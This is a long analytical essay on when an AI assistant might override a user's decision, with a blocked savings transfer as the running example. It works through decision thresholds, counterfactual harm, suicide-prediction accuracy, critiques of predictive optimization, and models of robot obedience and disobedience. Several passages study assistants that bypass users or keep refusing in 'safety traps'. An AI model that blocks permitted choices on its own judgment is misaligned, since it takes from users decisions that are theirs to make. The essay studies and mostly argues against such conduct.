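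Their simplest case can describe students at risk of dropping out. A student stays in college only if she has enough money and knows the mathematics she needs. A quarter of students lack the money, and a quarter, independently, lack the mathematics. In a typical group of 16, 9 have both, 3 lack only money, 3 lack only mathematics and 1 lacks both. The college can give each student financial aid or tutoring, but not both. Suppose it is considering tutoring.

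| What the college finds out | Students whose outcome it predicts correctly | Students it tutors | Students who stay as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will drop out | 16 of 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Who lacks only mathematics | 12 of 16 | 3 | 3 |

The perfect forecast identifies all 7 future dropouts but not what each of them needs, so 4 of the 7 get tutoring that doesn't keep them in college. If tutoring a student costs half as much as keeping one is worth, tutoring all 7 costs more than keeping the other 3 is worth, and the college would do better to ignore the forecast. Using the less accurate test still gains more than it costs.

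Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version of this for outcomes and circumstances that are each either good or bad. A perfect forecast of the outcome is the best single measurement at every possible cost of acting only if one action, which they call a sufficient action, would produce a good outcome for everyone. This conclusion usually holds when the forecast is combined with other measurements. If the forecast changes what the planner does, and no single action works for everyone in the cases where the plan changes, replacing the forecast with some other measurement gives better results.

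The proof assumes the planner can measure anything, including exact combinations of hidden circumstances. A real company has a limited set of facts, and a risk score may be the most useful of them. But blocking is not a sufficient action in the savings case, since half of the blocked users do badly anyway. A block may help a user if a swindler is after her money, but if the danger is that her business will run short of cash, keeping her from putting her savings into it could make failure more likely.

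*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of automated decision systems, distinguishes choosing people by their risk from choosing them by how much the intervention would improve their outcome. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because we already know what umbrellas do and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. But a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug will do for this patient.

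In practice, a person's risk can be unrelated to how much an intervention would help them. The survey describes a US programme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 on how long they were likely to claim benefits and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Its forecasts were better than those of earlier models in other states. But a 2003 evaluation by Black and colleagues found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Critics of predictive optimization have used this difference between risk and benefit to challenge risk scores in many institutions.

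Predictions can lead to effective help. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points, but an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that there can be moral reasons to put the people at highest risk first, even if others would gain more. This is a good argument when more people want help than can get it, but it doesn't justify overriding a user's wishes.

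### Forecasts that change the outcome

Acting on a forecast also makes its accuracy hard to judge. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) contrasts forecasting an outcome with steering it. If a school correctly identifies a pupil as likely to drop out and then helps her graduate, the forecast will look wrong because the help worked.

Forecasts that defeat themselves are therefore often welcome when they predict something bad, but dangerous when they predict something good. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. The patients with asthma had done better because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, not because asthma protects against pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to send low-risk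 patients home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. Zezulka and Genin describe a dispute over job training in which some officials want to withhold places from people at high risk of long-term unemployment, because they think training would be wasted on them. Swiss data suggest that these people gain more from training than others do, and that in the past they were less likely to get into the most effective programmes. If the officials withheld training, people with high risk scores would stay unemployed partly because they lacked it, and the scores would look accurate. Zezulka and Genin consider this mistake harder to detect than the one about asthma, because deaths among patients forecast to be at low risk at least alert the hospital to a problem.

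An assistant could cause either effect without blocking anything. A user who sees the 80% warning might keep back six months' rent and do well as a result. Or the assistant might send only half the money, leaving the business too short of cash to survive. The company would then count its forecast of regret as correct.

Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting the outcome under each available decision. For the savings case, this would mean replacing "80% likely to regret it" with "20% likely to do well if left alone, 50% if blocked". People who disagree about paternalism could use the same figures. Estimating these figures requires data on what happens under both decisions, and overrides reduce such data.

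### What an override hides

Suppose the trial persuades the company to block every user who scores 80%. Of every 100 users it blocks, 50 do well and 50 do badly. Twenty of the 100 would have done well without the block. They could all be among those who do well, all among those who do badly, or split between the two groups, and nothing in the company's records identifies them. The company may count every user who does well as a success for the block and every user who does badly as someone whose problems were too severe for it to help.

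Blocking the transfers also makes the forecast impossible to check. If lending conditions improved so that only 60% of such users would regret their transfers, the company wouldn't find out, because none of them would be making any. Liu, Raji and colleagues list overlap among the standard conditions for estimating a treatment effect. Overlap means that people of every kind must have some chance of receiving each decision. Blocking everyone above a threshold violates this condition for exactly the users who are blocked.

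The errors the company sees are mostly failures to intervene. A user who loses her savings after the assistant let her go ahead can complain and point to the loss, but if the assistant stops a user from starting a business that would have succeeded, she can't prove it and may not believe it herself. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to block too much.

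The obvious remedy is for the company to keep letting some transfers through at random. Kim and Perdomo prove that, with enough data from randomly assigned decisions, a company could train one model that supports nearly optimal decisions for many goals, as long as a decision about one person affects only that person's outcome. People who think users should be free to make transfers would have little reason to object to letting one in ten through, but more reason to object to the original trial, which blocked 100 people. If the company asked for consent first, it would learn mostly about people who don't mind being blocked.

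### Counterfactual harm

Two interventions can have the same average effect and harm very different numbers of people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that an AI agent should take this difference into account. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80 patients in 100 survive, but the first kills nobody and the second kills 10 patients who would have recovered without it.

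They define the harm an action does as the amount by which the person would have been better off under a default action, such as no treatment. The agent then maximizes expected benefit to the person minus an extra penalty for expected harm, scaled by λ, the agent's harm aversion. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the average result, and at λ = 2 it counts each unit of harm three times as heavily as a unit of benefit.

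One of the paper's examples is close to the savings case. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximizes her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 would become a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant scales the investment down or cancels it, and never makes the trade, because it treats market losses she chose to risk the same as losses it causes. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return, and makes the trade if it is sufficiently averse to harm.

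For a yes-or-no outcome, Watson and Beckers write the rule as follows:

act only if P(harm) < average effect / λ

The rule permits blocking when the share of users helped exceeds (1 + λ) times the share harmed. The share helped equals the average effect plus the share harmed, so the average effect must exceed λ times the share harmed. In the original savings trial, the average effect is 0.3 and the share harmed is at most 0.2. The rule therefore permits blocking for any λ below 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, even if the share harmed is as high as 0.2. At λ = 2, it permits blocking only if the block harms fewer than 15 users in 100, and we can't tell from the trial whether it does.

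Dawid and Senn think the whole approach is "dangerously misguided". Choosing the option with the better average result, given everything known about the patient, leads to the most recoveries, so any rule that sometimes chooses differently leads to fewer. In the example of the 49 men saved and 21 killed, a doctor who requires three times as much benefit as harm would withhold the drug, and 21% of men would survive instead of 49%. In the savings case, if the block helps 50 users and harms 20, every transfer would go through under the same rule, and 20 users would do well instead of 50. Dawid and Senn also object that the share harmed is usually unknown. Watson and Beckers reply that knowing a range for that share is sometimes enough, and that in one of Dawid and Senn's examples the rule with λ = 2 clearly recommends treatment.

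The objection about recoveries is very strong if only the number of good outcomes matters. Whether anything else matters is partly a dispute about acts and omissions. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, observe that penalizing harm treats killing a patient who would have lived as worse than failing to save one who would have died. They doubt that "first, do no harm" requires this, since doctors can meet the accepted standard of care with a treatment that harms some patients if its average results are good enough. But those patients can normally refuse the treatment, whereas an override is imposed on someone who has already said no, so it is more reasonable to give extra weight to the harm an override causes. What counts as harm also depends on the default. If the default were to hold every large transfer, letting one through would count as the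 harmful act.

The two camps agree more often when they take the person's own choice into account. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) prove that, with both trial data and data on free choices, an analysis of counterfactual harm detects harm in exactly the same cases as a comparison of average results made separately for people who would choose the treatment and people who wouldn't. In the savings example, both methods find that blocking harms users who refuse it, since 10 of the 50 do well when blocked and 15 when left alone, so both camps would let those users go ahead. They could still disagree where the people who refuse would do better on average if blocked, because the block might help most of them and harm the rest.

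## How likely harm must be before an override is worth making

Whether a block is worth making depends on how likely regret is, how much a correct block saves and how much a mistaken one costs. Say that a block saves the user H if she would have regretted the transfer, and costs her C if she would have been glad of it. If the probability of regret is p, the expected saving is pH and the expected cost is (1 − p)C. The saving is larger when

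p > C / (C + H)

Doctors have long used the same rule. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without further tests. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) counts Pauker and Kassirer's threshold among the most important advances in medical decision-making. *Decision curve analysis revisited* also derives the formula and adds that the ratio of the two losses is typically subjective and varies from patient to patient.

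In the savings case, suppose C is twice H, so stopping a transfer the user would have been glad of is twice as bad as letting through one she would regret. The threshold is then 2/3, or about 67%, and the 80% score is above it. Blocking transfers by 100 users with that score prevents a harm of H to each of 80 users and does a harm of 2H to each of the other 20, for a net gain of 40H.

H is the loss the block prevents, which may be smaller than the loss the transfer would cause, because many users do badly even when blocked. If the block rescues only half of those who would have regretted the transfer, the average saving halves and the threshold rises to 80%, so the assistant has no reason to act.

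### What moves the threshold

Most people dislike being overruled, even when the other party turns out to be right. If this makes every blocked user worse off by an amount D, the threshold becomes (C + D)/(C + H). In the savings case, the threshold reaches 80% when D is 0.4H. Once D is as large as H, no override is worth making, even if regret is certain.

Side effects play the same role in medicine, because everyone who takes a drug is exposed to them. For a patient who has a disease and may suffer another attack, Djulbegovic and colleagues divide the risk of harm from treatment by the share of attacks it prevents. If a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 3% of patients and prevents 75% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of a clot is above 4%. They then multiply this threshold by how much the patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the disease, so someone who dreads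 a bleed twice as much as a clot should take the drug only if her risk is above 8%. Two users with the same 80% score can likewise have different thresholds, because one may mind being overruled more than the other, and other people's records don't show how much either of them minds.

Irreversibility can raise or lower the threshold. If she could get half the money back when the business failed, H would be half as large and the threshold would be 80%. If the lease on her shop is available only until Friday, a mistaken block would end the project for good, and if that doubled C, the threshold would again be 80%. If she could start the same business next spring, C might fall to half of H, and the threshold to 33%. A block can be as irreversible as a transfer, though people who cite irreversibility as a reason for caution often mean that the assistant should step in.

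The formula also compares an override only with doing nothing, although the assistant could warn her instead. Suppose a warning leads 70% of the users who would regret the transfer to drop it, along with 10% of those who would have been glad they made it.

| Response to 100 users with a score of 80% | Stopped, would have regretted it | Stopped, would have been glad | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let every transfer through | 0 | 0 | 0 |
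| Warn, then let users decide | 56 | 2 | 52H |
| Override | 80 | 20 | 40H |

The override prevents 24 more regrets than the warning does, but it also stops 18 more good transfers, each of which counts twice as much as a regret. Under these assumptions, the override beats the warning only if the probability of regret is above 86%. A delay works the same way if it gives users time to reconsider.

### The user's choice as evidence

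After the warning, 42 of the 100 users still want to go ahead. Of these, 24 would regret it and 18 would be glad, so the probability of regret among them is 24/42, or 57%. That is below the 67% threshold, so overriding them would cause a net loss of 12H.

The probability falls because persisting is three times as common among users for whom the transfer is good (90% of them persist, compared with 30% of the others). Dividing the odds of regret by this ratio gives the updated odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the updated odds are 4 to 3, or a probability of 57%. Any ratio above two would bring the odds below the threshold of 2 to 1.

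The score doesn't account for her choice to go ahead after seeing the forecast, because the earlier users in the company's records chose to make the transfer without seeing it. A user who has read that four in five people like her regret the move, and still wants to make it, may know something that the company hasn't recorded.

Her choice isn't always decisive. If the score were 95%, the odds of 19 to 1 would fall to about 6 to 1, or 86%, and the formula would still favour blocking her. The ratio of three is also invented. To measure it, a company would have to show users the forecast, let those who persist go ahead, and later check how they fared.

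Sometimes a person's persistence after a warning is no evidence that the choice is good. A gambler may dismiss a warning because of a craving, and the people who crave the next bet most may be those it harms most. If persisting were twice as common among users who would regret the transfer as among those who would not, the odds of regret would double to 8 to 1, and its probability would rise from 80% to 89%. A swindler can also tell his victim in advance that the bank will try to scare her, so that the warning confirms his story. Her persistence then reflects his skill more than her knowledge of her own affairs, although a warning that described the trick might still work.

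A choice made in an acute suicidal crisis may not last. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), a review of the clinical evidence, reports that suicidal people are typically ambivalent, that their thoughts fluctuate considerably in intensity, and that they can move quickly from decision to action. Someone who refuses help at midnight may want it by morning. This is a good argument for a delay, which does little harm if she still wants the same thing the next day.

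A soft paternalist would allow interference in these situations. But the assistant has to recognize them, and most are rare among its users.

### Detecting a rare condition

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI calls this an initial estimate that may change significantly, because such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

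Suppose a hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity screens 100,000 users, about 150 of whom have the condition. It flags 135 of those 150, along with 1% of the 99,850 who don't have the condition, or about 999 people. Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 12%. Raising that value to 67% without losing sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.93%.

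Errors also accumulate with repeated checks. If the detector ran every week and its mistakes fell on users at random, about 41% of users without the condition would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as crime novelists and nurses. Most users would then be better off than if errors were random, but the people flagged repeatedly would be much worse off.

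Whether 12% is good enough depends on what the flag triggers. By the threshold formula, a response is worth making at 12% if a correct one prevents more than about 7.4 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Showing a helpline number easily meets this condition. Sending the police to someone's home might not, because the visit can frighten or endanger a person who was never at risk.

### How well models predict suicide and self-harm

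OpenAI's figure concerns signs already present in a conversation. Forecasting who will later attempt suicide is harder, and researchers have been trying for decades. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most had an overall classification accuracy of at least 0.80, but in most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged died by suicide.

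In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records to check whether newer methods had changed this. The table gives their results for cohort studies, which use a whole group of patients and keep the outcome at its true rate.

| Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
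|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm treated in hospital | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Either | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves, and most of their flags were wrong. Some studies had reported predictive values above 90%, but they used a case-control design, in which researchers pick people with the outcome and compare them with people without it. If half the people in a sample have harmed themselves, a flag will usually be right, so the predictive value is a poor guide to how often flags would be right in a clinic where 2% of patients will harm themselves.

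Spittal and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that is ten times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who won't. In the general population, where about 0.01% die by suicide in a year, 0.1% of its flags would be right. Among patients who have just left hospital after self-harm, 17% of its flags would be right for suicide and 66% for repeated self-harm. They conclude that the models are not accurate enough for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Hospitals should instead assess the needs of everyone they treat for self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare.

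Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) reject this test in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*. They argue that no predictive value is too low in itself, because the right threshold depends on the intervention. They cite an economic study of US primary care in which a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were worth their cost if as few as 0.8% of the flagged patients would attempt suicide. The figure for a course of cognitive behavioural therapy was 1.7%. The models that Spittal and colleagues reviewed had much higher predictive values, though in other groups of patients. Fazel helped to develop some of the best-known models, but the argument is sound, because an unneeded phone call costs very little, which makes C/(C + H) tiny.

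The same argument makes restrictive responses harder to justify. Teismann and colleagues write that labelling a patient high risk can lead clinics to postpone trauma therapy, restrict freedom of movement or refuse admission to some services. Decisions to confine someone also concern the next hours or days, when the probability of suicide is far lower than over a year. Using published suicide rates and the accuracy of older risk tools, Teismann and colleagues estimate that among patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, there would be about 77 false positives for every correct flag over a year, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day. Some of the false positives over the shorter periods are people who will die by suicide months later. A phone call might still help them, but a night's confinement would end long before they were in danger.

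Suppose preventing a death does 1,000 times as much good as a mistaken night in hospital does harm. The threshold would then be about 0.1%, and the one-day forecast, with a predictive value of about 0.02%, falls short of it. This applies only to a flag based on background risk. If a patient says she has pills and means to take them tonight, nobody needs a risk score. Teismann and colleagues discuss an approach in which clinicians respond to the severity of what is already happening instead of predicting what will happen.

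Later work by Fazel's group is more favourable to the models. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found 167 models and judged that five had predicted well in new groups of patients. They say pessimism about predicting suicide is not evidence-based, although only 14 of the 167 models had been tested on new data. In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) used the records of about 110,000 Swedish patients to build two new models, one for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and one for bipolar disorder. They tested both in Finland.

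Yu and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which applies the threshold formula to a whole group. It multiplies the number of mistaken flags by C/H and subtracts the result from the number of correct flags. At a threshold of 67%, each mistaken flag cancels two correct ones, while at 1% it takes 99 mistaken flags to cancel one correct one. At lower thresholds, both models had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one. Yu and colleagues recommend the models for low-intensity help such as more frequent appointments, not as grounds for an override.

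### When an agent gains by disobeying

The threshold formula takes the assistant's probability as given, but an assistant has to learn what is good for a user, partly from her requests. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a machine that learns this way serves its owner better than one that always follows orders.

In Milli and colleagues' model, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Each action has several features, and its value to her is a weighted sum of them. In each round she orders an action, and she is more likely to order a good one than a bad one but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates her weights from all her orders so far, including the latest, and takes the action that is best on that estimate. The gain from letting the robot choose, which they call the autonomy advantage, is the expected value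 of its action minus the expected value of the one she ordered.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" proves that a robot with the right model of the person giving it orders does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. This is because it can always choose to obey, and it departs from an order only when its best estimate of what she wants favours something else. If she never makes mistakes, the best robot always obeys her. If she does, it can do better than a robot that is never allowed to disobey, and its advantage grows as orders accumulate and her random mistakes cancel out.

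The proof assumes that the robot's model includes every feature she cares about. Suppose she gives 100 orders, each a choice between two options, and picks the better one 80 times. A robot that knows exactly what she wants gets all 100 right. But if 30 of the choices depend on something missing from its model, such as her wish to work for herself, and it gets all of those wrong, it is right 70 times, fewer than the 80 she would get from a robot that simply obeyed.

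Milli and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. Robots whose models lacked some features disobeyed too often and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues recommend including too many features in a robot's model rather than too few, and making the robot err on the side of obedience for now.

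The assistant has less evidence of what the user wants in the savings case than the robot had in the simulations. A robot that sees hundreds of similar orders can tell a slip from a preference, but a user puts her life savings into a business perhaps once, so the assistant probably has no earlier decision to compare it with.

In the original off-switch game of 2017, an AI system can act, wait for a person's approval or shut itself down. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the system and the person each see only part of the situation. It proves that the system may then have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person, because it has information she lacks. The system can always safely defer to someone who is both rational and fully informed. In the savings case, the assistant can make the user better informed by showing her the forecast, and it then has less reason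 to bypass her.

Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, models an assistant that may refuse orders to prevent harm, and identifies "safety traps", in which the assistant keeps avoiding harm and the person never reaches her goal. An assistant that blocked the transfer every month would be in such a trap, because it would prevent a failed business by never letting her start one. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that such a refusal is disobedience toward the user even when the developer designed it. An assistant that blocks her transfer is obeying its developer, so the block is justified only if the developer's model of what is good for her is right.

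### Acting only on confident cases

An assistant could also override the user only when it is very confident in its forecast. It would make fewer mistaken overrides but also prevent less harm. In one study that Spittal and colleagues cite, the 5% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days. A system that intervened only with those patients would have missed more than half of the people who died by suicide.

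A high score can also overstate the risk for some of the people who receive it. Suppose an assistant blocks a transfer only when it scores the user's chance of regret at about 95%, and 95 of every 100 such users would regret the transfer. Ninety of them might be new to business and have a 99% chance of regret, while the other ten might have run a business before and have a 59% chance. If the threshold for blocking is 67%, the assistant shouldn't block those ten, even though its score is accurate for the group as a whole.

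Models also tend to overestimate risk at the top of the scale, partly because the highest scores include many that are high because of error. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe models of suicide death that ranked people by risk fairly well but overstated the risk two to four times for the top 0.5% of scores. In the study by Yu and colleagues, only about one in 50 of the patients with bipolar disorder whose forecast was 5% or higher died by suicide. Overestimates at high scores affected fewer than 2% of the patients in the Finnish test, so overall calibration was still good. Yu and colleagues deal with the problem by capping every forecast at 5%. That works for a tool that schedules appointments, but an assistant that overrides only at high scores would be acting on the least reliable forecasts.

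Milli and colleagues propose a different reason to abstain, which is that the model fits the person poorly. Their robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks how often the person gives an order that would make no sense on any weighting of the features it knows. If this happens often, the robot concludes that its model lacks something the person cares about and keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were. The model's confidence in a forecast can't replace this check, because the model calculates that confidence from the same incomplete set of facts.

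The makers of an assistant could at least test its calibration among the users it would block, instead of among all users, but they would have to let some of those users go ahead.

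## The case against predictive optimization, and the replies

Courts, hospitals and employers acted on forecasts about individuals long before AI assistants could, and the best-known general criticism of the practice is about these institutions. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that systems that make such forecasts should be considered illegitimate until their developers show otherwise.

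### The definition and the eight systems

By their definition, predictive optimization uses machine learning, predicts a future outcome, and makes decisions about individuals based on that prediction. A college that admits everyone above a fixed test score does not use machine learning. One that trains a model to copy its admissions officers does not predict a future outcome. One that ranks high schools by how well their pupils will do and admits from the best ones makes decisions about schools, not individuals. A college that uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades, and admits those with the highest forecasts, meets all three conditions. The assistant that blocks a transfer because of an 80% score also meets them.

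Wang and colleagues looked for real cases in 387 news articles, research papers, reports and contest descriptions, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the New York Times. They found 47 possible examples and kept eight that were widespread, still in use, reasonably well documented and important in people's lives. The table is based on their work.

| System | What it predicts | What the prediction is for |
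|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Re-arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Releasing a defendant before trial, or setting bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years | Investigating a family for child maltreatment |
| HireVue | Success in a job | Hiring or interviewing an applicant |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out of college, defined differently by each college | Offering a student help |
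| Upstart | Repayment or future salary | Granting a loan and setting its rate |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether someone was judged to be at high risk | Requesting a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Healthcare costs | Giving a patient extra care |
| Velogica | Death, or lapse of the policy | Selling life insurance and setting its price |

They then checked each of the eight systems for seven shortcomings and found some evidence in all 56 cases. The evidence is concrete in 22 cases and partial or circumstantial in the other 34. COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which researchers have studied most, account for 12 of the 22, and Velogica for none. Wang and colleagues blame the gaps in the evidence on companies' secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible. But because of those gaps, their general claim rests less on the record of the eight systems than on their argument that the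 shortcomings come from the way such systems are built.

### The seven shortcomings

Wang and colleagues begin with the difference between predicting an outcome and improving it. Setting high bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. Reminding defendants of their court dates reduces missed appearances, but no one could learn this from a risk score.

Developers also tend to predict a stand-in for what they care about. ImpactPro is supposed to find patients who need more care, but it predicts what their care will cost. Less is often spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the tool understated Black patients' needs.

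A model may also be used on people unlike those in its training data. The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pretrial decisions, was developed using 1.5 million cases from 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that adopted it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool's thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

Prediction itself also has limits. COMPAS had access to 137 facts about each defendant, but a simple model with two facts predicted almost as well, and so did people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. Wang and colleagues also cite Epic's tool for predicting sepsis. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a 2021 study found 0.63. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of automated decision systems, add that the tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. But sepsis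 is a biological event, so this failure is probably better evidence about moving a model between hospitals than about how predictable people's lives are.

Errors also fall unequally on different groups, and better engineering cannot fully prevent this. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. It therefore flags 40 reoffenders and 10 others in the first group, and 16 reoffenders and 4 others in the second. That means it wrongly flags 20% of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend, but only 5% of the 80 in the second. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot equalize all three percentages between them.

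People need a way to challenge mistakes, and providing one takes up the staff time that the system was meant to save. The Netherlands used an automated system to find welfare fraud, and about 30,000 parents were wrongly accused, many because of incorrect data. The scandal brought down the government. The system was meant to detect fraud, not forecast it, so the case falls slightly outside the definition of predictive optimization, but a parent accused of fraud she might commit next year would find it even harder to prove the accusation wrong.

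Finally, people change their behaviour to suit the measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A proposed US system would have given kidneys to the patients likely to gain the most years of life from them. The proposal failed partly because it would have given patients less reason to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would have had a better chance of a transplant.

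### Which shortcomings apply to an assistant

The problems with the forecast itself all apply to an assistant serving its own user. Its makers cannot wait five years to learn who regrets a transfer, so they would probably predict something quicker to observe, such as complaints or attempts to get the money back. A user who lost her savings but was glad she had tried would be wrongly counted as regretting the transfer if she complained. If the makers trained the model on customers of one bank, or in years of cheap credit, its 80% might be wrong for her.

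Unequal errors matter here for a different reason than in hiring. An employer who wrongly rejects one applicant gives the job to another, whereas blocking a transfer benefits no other user. If people with volatile incomes regret such transfers more often, the assistant will block a larger share of those among them who would have done well, as in the example of the two groups. It would then be keeping people from starting businesses partly because others with similar incomes had failed.

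The effort needed to hear objections depends much more on the institution. A court or a welfare office needs staff to hear appeals, but a user is already talking to her assistant and can correct a mistake in one sentence. But she can't dismiss an override just by disagreeing, as she can a warning.

Gaming, too, comes mostly from the power to refuse. A user has good reason to be honest with an assistant that only gives advice, but if it can block her, she has a reason to split the transfer into small payments or leave out the business. She then loses the advice as well.

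Facebook's suicide prediction is the closest of the eight to the savings case, because the company acts on its users for their own good. The model learns from users' reports about their friends and from what moderators did next, so it predicts other people's alarm rather than suicide. Facebook has published no accuracy figures. Users can't opt out, and a flag can bring the police to someone's door. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that people with untreated mental illness are sixteen times as likely as others to be killed in encounters with the police. They also point out that people who know they are being watched change what they write, which could discourage some from mentioning suicidal thoughts.

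### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues argue that a legitimate system must at least deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise, though they don't defend a full theory of legitimacy. Because the same shortcomings keep recurring, they want developers to have to show that their systems do no harm, instead of leaving civil-rights groups to show that each new system does. Developers without satisfying answers could not go ahead.

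To make this practical, they wrote 27 questions, two to five for each shortcoming. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a short account of the project, suggests that campaigners use the questions to challenge systems and developers use them to check their own.

They apply the standard more strictly in some cases than in others. A travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday and sends those people advertisements has little to justify. They require more justification if a government makes the decision, if people can't go elsewhere, if the consequences are severe, or if the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. These considerations conflict in the case of the blocked transfer. A private company runs the assistant, and the user may be able to switch to another, but her life savings are at stake and the block is plainly a burden.

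"Against Predictive Optimization" also accepts that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse, including shutting the system down. It proposes alternatives such as lotteries among qualified applicants and simple public categories, like the age groups and occupations that US states used to ration the first Covid vaccines. Institutions often need such a rule because somebody has to decide who gets a kidney or whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Nobody else has to decide what a user does with her savings, so leaving the decision to her is always a workable alternative to overriding her.

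### Human judges are often worse

Critics of these systems have to compare them with the people who would otherwise decide. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions of outcomes such as success in training or reoffending with those of a simple statistical rule. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better. William Grove and colleagues made the same kind of comparison across 136 studies in 2000. Statistical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in a third to a half of the studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%.

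Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar advantage over judges in 2018, using records of more than 700,000 defendants in New York City. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up for trial, which makes judges hard to compare with a model. To address this, the researchers relied on the fact that lenient and strict judges receive similar cases, so lenient judges release many defendants like those strict judges jail. In their simulations, following the model's ranking would have reduced missed court appearances by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances.

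This is strong evidence against leaving such predictions to unaided experts, but weaker evidence for machine learning, since most of the rules in the older studies were simple enough to work out by hand. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, but say that well-designed simple formulas, which people can understand and dispute, are about as accurate as machine learning on many tasks. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, objects to comparing models with individual human judgment. Bureaucracies, rather than individuals using their own judgment, usually make decisions about jobs, credit and college places. Their rules usually require them to give reasons and correct errors, and a model that replaces a bureaucracy may remove those protections.

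An accurate ranking can also produce many individual mistakes. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed predicting which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement, too soon to benefit from it. Withholding surgery from the riskiest 10% would have avoided 10,512 futile operations, but also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The forecast would therefore have been wrong for nearly four in five of the patients made to wait. That may still be defensible when other patients get the operations, but no other patient benefits from an override.

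### Modest accuracy can still direct help

A forecast doesn't have to be very accurate to help an agency find people in trouble. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study an agency that wants to find the worst-off members of a population and can screen only some of it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are in the worst-off group, and forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves. Their formula then gives these results:

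| What the agency does | People screened | Worst-off people found | Others screened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens at random | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Uses forecasts with an R-squared of 0.25 | 200 | 87 | 113 |
| Uses the same forecasts and screens twice as many | 400 | 138 | 262 |
| Screens as few, with an R-squared of 0.45 | 200 | 109 | 91 |

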